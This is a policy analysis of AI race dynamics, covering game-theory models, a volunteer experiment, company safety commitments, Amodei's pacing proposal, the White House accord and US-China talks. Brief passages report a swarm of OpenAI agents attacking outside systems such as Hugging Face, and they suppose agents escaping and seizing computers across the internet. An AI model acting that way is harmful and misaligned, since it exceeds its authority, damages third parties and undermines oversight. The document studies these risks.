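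When c is 25, a country that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too (60 instead of 51). Mutual restraint is then stable, since neither country gains by abandoning it alone. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 35 by joining in and only 19 by holding back. In this example, restraint is the better choice only if a country thinks its rival is less than 36% likely to accelerate. Two governments that both preferred restraint could still race because neither trusted the other enough.

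Mutual restraint would be easier to sustain if the payoffs for finishing first and second were closer. If the second country could expect 60 from AGI instead of 20, the gain from accelerating would fall from 16 to 8, and a loss of 10 from accelerating would be enough to make mutual restraint stable. A decisive military advantage for the first country would widen the gap by making its payoff (A) much larger than the second country's (B).

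### What changes if the choice repeats?

Countries and companies can change their pace over time. In a second version of the game, the players choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and they earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if careful development earns more than accelerating in those rounds and AGI is probably still far off. For AI companies, though, the early earnings from a better model probably favor speed.

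Repetition also makes punishment possible. Suppose both countries agree to be careful, and if one accelerates, both accelerate from the next round onward. Suppose also that c is still 10, that neither country earns anything before AGI arrives, and that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. A country that keeps the agreement expects 60. One that breaks it has a 10% chance of getting 66 and a 90% chance of ending up in a full race worth 50, so it expects only 51.6.

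Breaking the agreement becomes worthwhile once the chance of AGI arriving before the other side reacts exceeds 62.5%, so an agreement that works while AGI is distant can fail as AGI gets close. Secrecy can also make breaking the agreement worthwhile, as when the chance of AGI is still 10% a round but the other side takes ten rounds to notice.

### From countries to companies

The simplest version of this model has two identical countries with the same beliefs about the risks. Disagreement about those risks could make restraint harder. If one country thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 25, the first will accelerate whatever the second does. The second, if it understands this, will accelerate too, so a confident developer can draw a worried one into a race.

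Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one developer wins, which may make racing look more attractive than it is. If several developers reached AGI within a few months of each other and could all sell it, finishing first might be worth only slightly more than finishing later. They also assume that governments direct their countries' companies, which isn't how the American industry works. A company has another reason to hurry, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside it.

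Gan (2026) tries to measure these pressures with a three-company model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate the engineering behind machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

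The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then calculated how strongly companies would have to want to win to justify that speed, so the results don't predict how fast real companies will go. The common rule is also close to a halt. Compute keeps growing in the model, so halving the share spent on making models more capable delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months. By Gan's formula, stretching the takeoff to 69 months would mean cutting that share from 50% to less than 0.1%.

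One reason the companies race is to win customers. Removing that contest and leaving everything else alone eliminates more than 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk. The contest's share is smaller when the pressures are removed in a different order, and the average over both orders is 65%. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety benefit.

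### More competitors and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which AI teams gain speed by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that all goes well and a 30% chance of disaster.

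The teams' choices also depend on how much skill varies between teams, since careless teams find it harder to win when skill matters more. Another factor is what the researchers call enmity, which ranges from zero to one. At zero, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at one, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When enmity between teams is at its maximum, and the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams gives as much advantage as abandoning all precautions, the risk depends on the number of teams. If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five, because a team has less to lose by cutting safety when it is unlikely to win anyway. With two teams and half the enmity, the risk falls to zero.

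Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own or each other's skill. In the same example, if each team learns its own skill, the risk rises from 50% to 67% with two teams and from 80% to 83% with five. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. If everyone's skill is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. These results might seem to suggest that AI companies should keep their capabilities secret.

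In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can each stop for good, and the risk of a disaster that ruins both depends on how far the leader has gone. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further, the race ends in time to avoid certain disaster. Each company knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. But if companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may keep going until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to respond in time.

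These papers are about different kinds of information. A leader can be frightened into hurrying when it learns that a rival is only slightly behind, but learning that the rival has stopped can reassure the leader. AI companies now know a lot about how close their rivals are, because outsiders rank new models within days of release. They know much less about whether a rival has slowed its research, which is hard to see from outside the company.

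### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and ask when joining a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. In their model, two countries each choose to pause or race, and a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both. Racing also makes winning more likely. In one of their main cases, where the countries are equal, racing raises a country's chance of beating a rival that pauses from 50% to 82%.

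In the harshest version, the winner takes everything. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth some negative amount. The paper's formulas give these results:

| Result | Cost of catastrophe, equal countries | Cost of catastrophe, leader with an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
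| Both pause only if they trust each other | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A government would race if it thought catastrophe was only as bad as victory was good. If catastrophe were five times as bad as that, two evenly matched countries could both pause, but only if each trusted the other to do the same. A country that is clearly ahead may prefer to pause because it will probably win anyway. The follower may still race if that is its only realistic chance of winning.

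Human extinction would presumably harm a country far more than 8.9 times as much as winning could benefit it. The case for a pause in this model therefore depends heavily on whether governments believe the 15% estimate. Roussel and colleagues based it on surveys of AI researchers, but it is still a judgment about something that has never happened. If racers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and racing still helped them just as much, the catastrophe would have to be far worse before either country paused.

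A pause in the model also differs from a real moratorium, because it removes all the danger while one of the two countries still ends up with superintelligence and wins. This is closer to building superintelligence very carefully than to not building it, and it makes a pause look better than it might be in practice. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

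### An experiment with volunteers

All of these models assume that people calculate what is best for them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people actually do by pairing 338 participants, recruited online, as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps.

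Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. Against a rival who chose safely, an unsafe choice earned 2.4 points and a safe one earned 1. Against a rival who chose unsafely, the scores were 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, or 50 in a tie.

A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. This risk grew with the share of unsafe choices the player had made, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe development half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

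The results supported none of the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People in the 90% group didn't choose unsafe development significantly less often than those in the 60% group. People's willingness to take risks in a separate test didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group later.

The game's scoring may explain part of the first result. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who are always safe each expect 59 points. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize and expects about 103 points in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group. One unsafe choice therefore brought a large gain in both groups, and the higher maximum risk hardly reduced it.

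Fernández Domingos and Han also found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 1.8 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to roughly 65%. Players who started with an unsafe choice tended to make more unsafe choices later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two full analyses and not significant in the other. After a player had chosen unsafe development, the pattern seemed to reverse, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

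The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The patterns also don't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, because each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race. A stronger test would pair people with a computer that made unsafe choices at random. It would also include people with no rival. Everyone in this experiment had one, so the results can't show how they would have behaved without competition.

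A game played by volunteers for points can show that people sometimes copy a rival's risky behavior even when they could lose everything, but not how often AI companies do so. An executive answers to lawyers, investors and safety staff, and has months to decide. A company's mistakes can also hurt outsiders, whereas a setback in this game hurt only the player who took the risk.

### Releasing early and testing less

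Evidence about companies' motives comes mainly from leaks, interviews and their own policies. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 after telling staff to prepare a chatbot within about two weeks. The New York Times later reported that some executives had worried a rival would release one first. They also wanted feedback from users.

After ChatGPT's release, a Google presentation said the company would "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI, according to The New York Times. In March 2023, two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the release of its chatbot, Bard, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google released it anyway, with limits, and called it an experiment. A Microsoft executive had told colleagues it would be a "fatal error" to worry about problems they could fix later. He argued that the first company to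 introduce a product would win in the long run simply because it had started first, though history gives reason to doubt this.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into one week to meet its launch date. The company replied that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. The date suggests OpenAI had Google in mind, though companies also like to make announcements when journalists are already watching the industry.

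In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to check new models, down from several months. People who knew about the tests blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4.

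Some dangers take time to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that certain dangerous abilities became apparent only two months into the work. Shorter testing isn't always worse, since software can run tests in an hour that might take a person weeks. But automated tests mostly look for problems somebody has already thought of, so they can't fully replace longer testing.

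Developers also push their staff to work faster. Abraham and colleagues cite Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who urged the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. This is good evidence that Brin felt competitive pressure, but long hours don't necessarily mean weaker safety tests.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In the same month as the report on its testing, OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks from its models. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

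Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In OpenAI's favor, the announcement would let outsiders challenge its reasoning. But the promise to stay more protective than a careless rival is weak, because the minimum falls with the rival's standards. If the rival had no safeguards, almost any precaution would be enough. The condition on overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met it.

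Google DeepMind also wrote in its 2025 safety framework that its measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Such a clause is reasonable for one company, but if every company has one, a single careless developer can allow all the others to relax their safety measures.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped the general commitment to pause development from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The 2024 version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

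Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that making commitments alone hadn't seemed sensible "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Semafor noted that Amodei and Hassabis had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

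Competition was only one of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the change. The company had also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they could help someone make a weapon. By the time longer studies were finished, more powerful models were available. Some of the strictest security measures might also be impossible without government help, and Washington had become less interested in regulating AI.

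Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put stricter safeguards in place in May 2025. But the company could take these steps without great sacrifice. It dropped its commitment to pause before it had to decide whether to give up a lot to keep it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect in July 2026, argues that a careful developer that paused alone could make the world less safe. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic changed its rules because it expected this problem, though the policy acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen".

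The argument is similar to the one in the RAND game, where a careful player whose rival is certain to accelerate loses a lot by holding back and doesn't reduce the shared danger. But in that game the danger is equally large whether one player accelerates or both do. If each additional company racing at the frontier adds risk, a company that pauses alone removes at least some of it. Gan's model supports this view, though the benefit of pausing alone is much smaller than when everyone slows down.

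The new policy does contain promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. They apply to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing the risk, it promises to match their precautions and to delay until it can.

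Both conditions will be hard to meet. OpenAI and Anthropic have traded the lead within weeks, and both keep their best models private, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. One careless competitor would release it from the second promise. Anthropic added in April that it might pause in other circumstances too, and the July version says it would "strongly consider" doing so. This leaves the decision to its leaders when competition is likely to be most intense.

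According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on changes to that policy, the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The commentary reports that Holden Karnofsky, who supported the rewrite, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments in the first place. A company probably shouldn't keep a rule it now believes makes the world more dangerous. But rivals and governments now have less reason to rely on the next promise, and the games above show how much restraint depends on that kind of trust.

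### When companies held models back

Developers have sometimes delayed a model despite competition. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to produce misleading text. It released smaller versions first, then the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, and released it in August.

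Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 limited who could misuse the model, but Anthropic could still use it and work on its successor. Holding back a release can cost a company sales without slowing its research, so it is easier than the kind of pause Anthropic's old policy required. There is little public evidence of a leading developer stopping work on a more capable model because it was too dangerous.

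Anthropic had an early version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it, partly because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI started one a few months later by releasing ChatGPT. Anthropic had given up its chance to be first with consumers. When it first released Claude to the public in March 2023, Google and Microsoft were already hurrying to catch up with OpenAI.

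## Can rival developers slow down together?

In its 2018 charter, a short public statement of its principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was worried about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The two sides would work out the details, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

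OpenAI has never announced that a rival has met this test, and the wording makes it easy to avoid saying that one has. OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival is safe enough and close enough. It defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work" but gives no way to measure this. The rival also has to be ahead. If OpenAI thought Anthropic had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years but put its own chance at 65%, it could keep competing without breaking its commitment.

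Keeping the promise would also cost OpenAI far more now. In 2018 it was a nonprofit with no major product. Today it has large data center bills and investors waiting for it to list its shares.

The charter survived OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and was still on its website in June 2026. But in April 2026, Sam Altman published a new set of principles. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes them as more political and less focused on AGI. The new principles no longer mention stepping aside for a rival, according to index.vn's *openai updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. It's unclear whether OpenAI would still honor that promise.

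### Amodei's plan

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every developer slow down, so that none would have to concede to its rivals. He calls this pacing, which means continuing to improve frontier models but deliberately doing so more slowly than is possible.

One of Amodei's reasons was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that summer, including those of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

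Others had called for a pause in 2023, but Amodei thinks it would have achieved little then. Models couldn't yet act coherently on their own or deceive people in significant ways, so researchers had little to study. Now they have plenty, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps, which developers and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
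2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, and check that they comply.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. Amodei compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators would check a company's training methods as well as its finished models. This would also help with the later steps, because evaluators working on site might notice a training run that was supposed to have stopped.

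Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's leaders soon backed the call for pacing, although Altman and Musk had been on opposite sides of a trial only four months earlier. Jensen Huang disagreed. His company, Nvidia, earns its money from chips, and developers might buy fewer of them if development slowed.

Investors also had reason to dislike the idea. Slower growth would make it harder for developers to pay for the data centers they have reserved. Shares in AI companies fell, and OpenAI put off its stock market listing. The calls for pacing may not have been the main reason for the delay, because OpenAI's revenue also stopped growing that autumn.

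President Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins." On that view, even a slowdown by every American company would be a mistake unless China slowed down too.

### Why competitors can't simply agree

Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to release better models before July, their customers would wait longer for them and might pay more for the old ones. The law is meant to prevent this kind of harm.

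Good intentions are not a reliable defense under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that competitors could not justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar claim.

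The government also has reason to be suspicious when rivals coordinate the pace of research. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. An agreement to hold back technology can protect the public or save companies money, and an official who sees only the agreement may not be able to tell which purpose it serves.

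Companies can usually share safety research, develop common tests and lobby together for a law. Each can also slow down on its own. Congress could exempt a pacing agreement from the Sherman Act. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can also sponsor voluntary agreements that give companies a defense against antitrust suits, as the government did in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to Amodei's second step, but the federal government could remove that obstacle if it wanted companies to slow down.

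Even with legal permission, the companies would have to agree on what to limit and when to start. A freeze on new models favors whichever company has just released the best one. If a six-month freeze had begun during the 19 days when GPT-6 Astra led, OpenAI would have kept its advantage for more than six months, and Anthropic would have had to hold back a better product. A limit on computing power for research would be harder on companies that rely on very large training runs than on those with more efficient methods.

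The companies also have little reason to trust one another. When Anthropic fell out with the Defense Department, OpenAI stepped in within hours. A developer considering a joint slowdown would have to ask whether its rivals might take its customers in the same way.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives who signed were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document calls for four layers of protection at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

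- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and afterwards
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the whole system

The controls are supposed to cover biological, chemical and computer security risks and to stop models from breaking into other systems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of this is legally binding, though Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

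Officials and executives met on December 3 to set deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for board reviews and minimum standards for internal controls. The standards are due by January 31, 2027.

The accord overlaps with Amodei's first step but leaves out the second. An auditor can establish that a company watches its models closely, but the company could pass every audit while doubling the speed of its research. This helps explain how Huang could sign the accord after opposing a slowdown. If the companies later agreed on a speed limit, the auditors could check compliance. Their usefulness depends largely on how much they can see and whether a company can replace an auditor it dislikes.

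### What OpenAI and Google have promised

OpenAI went beyond the accord in November by starting its own trial of embedded evaluators. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will assess whether OpenAI's models are aligned and whether its safeguards and monitoring work. The trial's rules provide for a secure place to work on site, discussions with employees, and a way to settle disputes. The rules also cover conflicts of interest and when the evaluators can publish their findings.

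On November 30, OpenAI also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose shared safety standards but say it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in intelligence.

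A limit on how intelligent AI can become does not limit how quickly developers reach that level. If AI reached the agreed level in one year instead of five, developers would have kept to the limit but had much less time to prepare. The limit also requires a way to measure intelligence "relative to people", which is difficult when a model can be far better than experts at mathematics but worse than an office worker at judging which of its findings matter.

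Google's leaders supported pacing in September, but the company's clearest commitment is the accord itself.

| Company | Main commitments, autumn 2026 | Do they slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accord, embedded evaluators, a delayed training run and a 14-day wait | Yes, by weeks |
| OpenAI | Accord and a trial of embedded evaluators | Not directly |
| Google | Accord | Not directly |
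| Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI | Accord | Not directly |

The executives could commit to outside checks without knowing what their rivals would do, because the checks cost little and might reassure customers.

### Anthropic slows down alone

Amodei published his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on the same day as OpenAI's statement, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei (2026) suggests that any law on frontier AI should require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. He suggests the law should also impose a speed limit on AI that improves AI and control the pace of frontier development more generally.

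The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to develop more capable ones. Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to improve the capabilities of future models.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work. A commenter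 quoted under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argued that such transfers make Anthropic's sacrifice larger than the delay alone.

A six-week delay is significant in this market. GPT-6 Astra was the leading model for less than half that time, and six weeks is nearly half the lead that the best closed models had over the best open-weight model in December. But Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models and planning the next one during the delay, so it probably loses much less than six weeks of progress.

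Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day its essay announced a short delay. Anthropic had also published its results on lattice cryptography, so the essay may not have caused the rise. Still, this is some evidence that a public company can announce a short delay without a collapse in its share price. A six-month delay while OpenAI and Google kept releasing models would be a much harder test.

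### What a waiting period achieves

A 60-day wait delays progress by much less than 60 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model would let a company do research 20% faster. In 60 days with the old model, the company does work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so it loses only 10 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 30 days.

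The rule therefore has the most effect when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is also when an intelligence explosion is most likely. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from accelerating out of control.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the total effect of waiting periods using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait after each new frontier model, which Amodei wants required by law, delays superintelligence by 126 days. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted, delays it by 37 days. Both estimated delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said would make a big difference.

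Both figures depend on a forecast, and a slower takeoff with more generations of models could change them. The calculation also leaves out what safety researchers might learn by studying a powerful model for two months before anyone uses it to build the next one. But the basic point holds whatever the forecast, because a company can keep using its second-best model while it waits to use its best.

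Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks even less of the 14-day version. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50, when he thought the only sensible thing was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the 14-day version to slowing by only five kilometers an hour. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from its most dangerous stage. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, even if nobody did any useful research during them.

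Competition probably explains the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days proposed for the law, since a wait required by law would also apply to OpenAI and Google.

### Can the United States afford it?

Avi Parrack of Forethought tried to answer Trump's objection in October in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). He assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks whether it would make the United States lose its lead over China. He concludes that it probably wouldn't, because the most important American advantage is compute. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, a lead that would take years to close, while its lead in research is only a few months.

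He uses "pacing" to mean running research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that companies use for it, while they go on selling AI as before. A cap on research would hurt a developer's finances less than a cap on sales, because the developer could use the chips freed from research to serve customers.

Compute affects the speed of research in two ways. It lets people run more experiments at once, and it runs the AI systems that increasingly do the research. But ten times the compute doesn't make research ten times faster, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good AI. Those two numbers imply that speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, which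 gives the following trade-off:

| Research compute, compared with the Chinese laboratory | Share of the American laboratory's compute | Research speed, compared with the Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 100% | 1.9 times |
| 2 times | 57% | 1.4 times |
| Equal | 29% | Equal |

The American laboratory could match its rival's pace with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used a little over half for development, it would still advance faster than its rival.

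Parrack makes a similar calculation for the whole country, supposing that China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China puts half a unit into research and American developers together match that, the United States has 8.5 units left to run AI in its economy and armed forces, 17 times the half unit China has left.

He adds that pacing might not slow the United States down much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and slower development could avoid some of them. It would also give companies time to improve their security. If they don't, China could steal an American model and quickly erase the lead. These are sensible points, although OpenAI's experience shows only that setbacks cause delays. A company that moved more slowly might still have some of these setbacks.

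Parrack considers three ways the compute argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute when American companies can't. If China merged four laboratories of equal size, they would have slightly more compute than the leading American company, four units to 3.5, and the American company's 1.9-fold speed advantage would disappear. The United States would still have nine times China's compute in total, but it would be split among companies. They could respond by working together, but competition law and mutual distrust would make that difficult.

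Export controls might also fail while the United States was going slowly. If smuggling, foreign data centers and legal sales doubled China's compute, the American laboratory's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75, and its research would be only about 1.3 times as fast as China's. This is the most serious of the three objections, given how many chips the U.S. government has already licensed for sale to China and how many have arrived there illegally. A government that wanted to slow American research would have even more reason to enforce its export controls.

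Third, the United States could lose its lead by accident. Estimates of China's position already differ by months, and Chinese developers may be hiding their best models. If the United States discovered that it was four months behind, it could catch up in about four and a half months by researching at 1.9 times China's speed. But the 1.9 figure assumes that both countries have equally good AI, and if China's were better by then, that would speed up its research. This mistake would be manageable if AI were improving steadily, but much more dangerous during an intelligence explosion.

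The estimate strongly supports the claim that the United States could slow down moderately, given its present advantage in chips. It doesn't show that any one company could, because America's ninefold compute advantage over China doesn't protect Anthropic from OpenAI. The argument therefore supports a rule for all American developers much better than it supports restraint by one of them.

### What would China accept?

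Amodei's third step is an understanding with China, but he also wants to keep the chip controls that hold China back. China would have to agree to a slower race while the United States kept its lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, so that China has something to gain from a mutual slowdown.

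In the RAND example, reaching AGI first is worth 100 to a country, reaching it second is worth 20, and a race lowers each side's payoff by 10. These values show how such a threat could work. If China has a 30% chance of winning, racing is worth 34 to it on average. A deal that guarantees it second place is worth only 20, so China refuses. If the United States could cut China's chance of winning to 10%, racing would be worth 18 and China would do better to sign.

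The United States could get the same result more gently by promising to share enough of the benefits to make second place worth 40. China would then prefer the deal even with a 30% chance of winning. But China would have to believe that the United States would keep the promise once it had superintelligence and no longer needed China's cooperation. The threat has a similar weakness, because China has to believe that the United States will stop throttling it after it signs. A policy of keeping chip controls whatever happens gives China no reason to believe that.

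China can also make threats. In September 2026, the US government was still trying to restore normal shipments of rare earths and other critical minerals from China.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that month and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, a much smaller step than a slowdown. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange by November. Both governments confirmed the incident channel, but the summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

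An incident channel between the American and Chinese governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, for example, officials could explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an act of war. But the channel wouldn't slow AI development in either country. To limit the pace, the two governments would also need a way to inspect each other's data centers or track each other's chips, and neither has publicly agreed to that.

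### Who should set the pace?

Some critics think Anthropic's approach is far too weak for the dangers Amodei describes. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown could not last long enough. Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

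Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes careful development can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The disagreement over a pause is largely about how hard alignment is. The United States might be able to slow down by itself for a year or two, if that were enough time to solve most of the problem, but it would need China's agreement if the work would take ten years.

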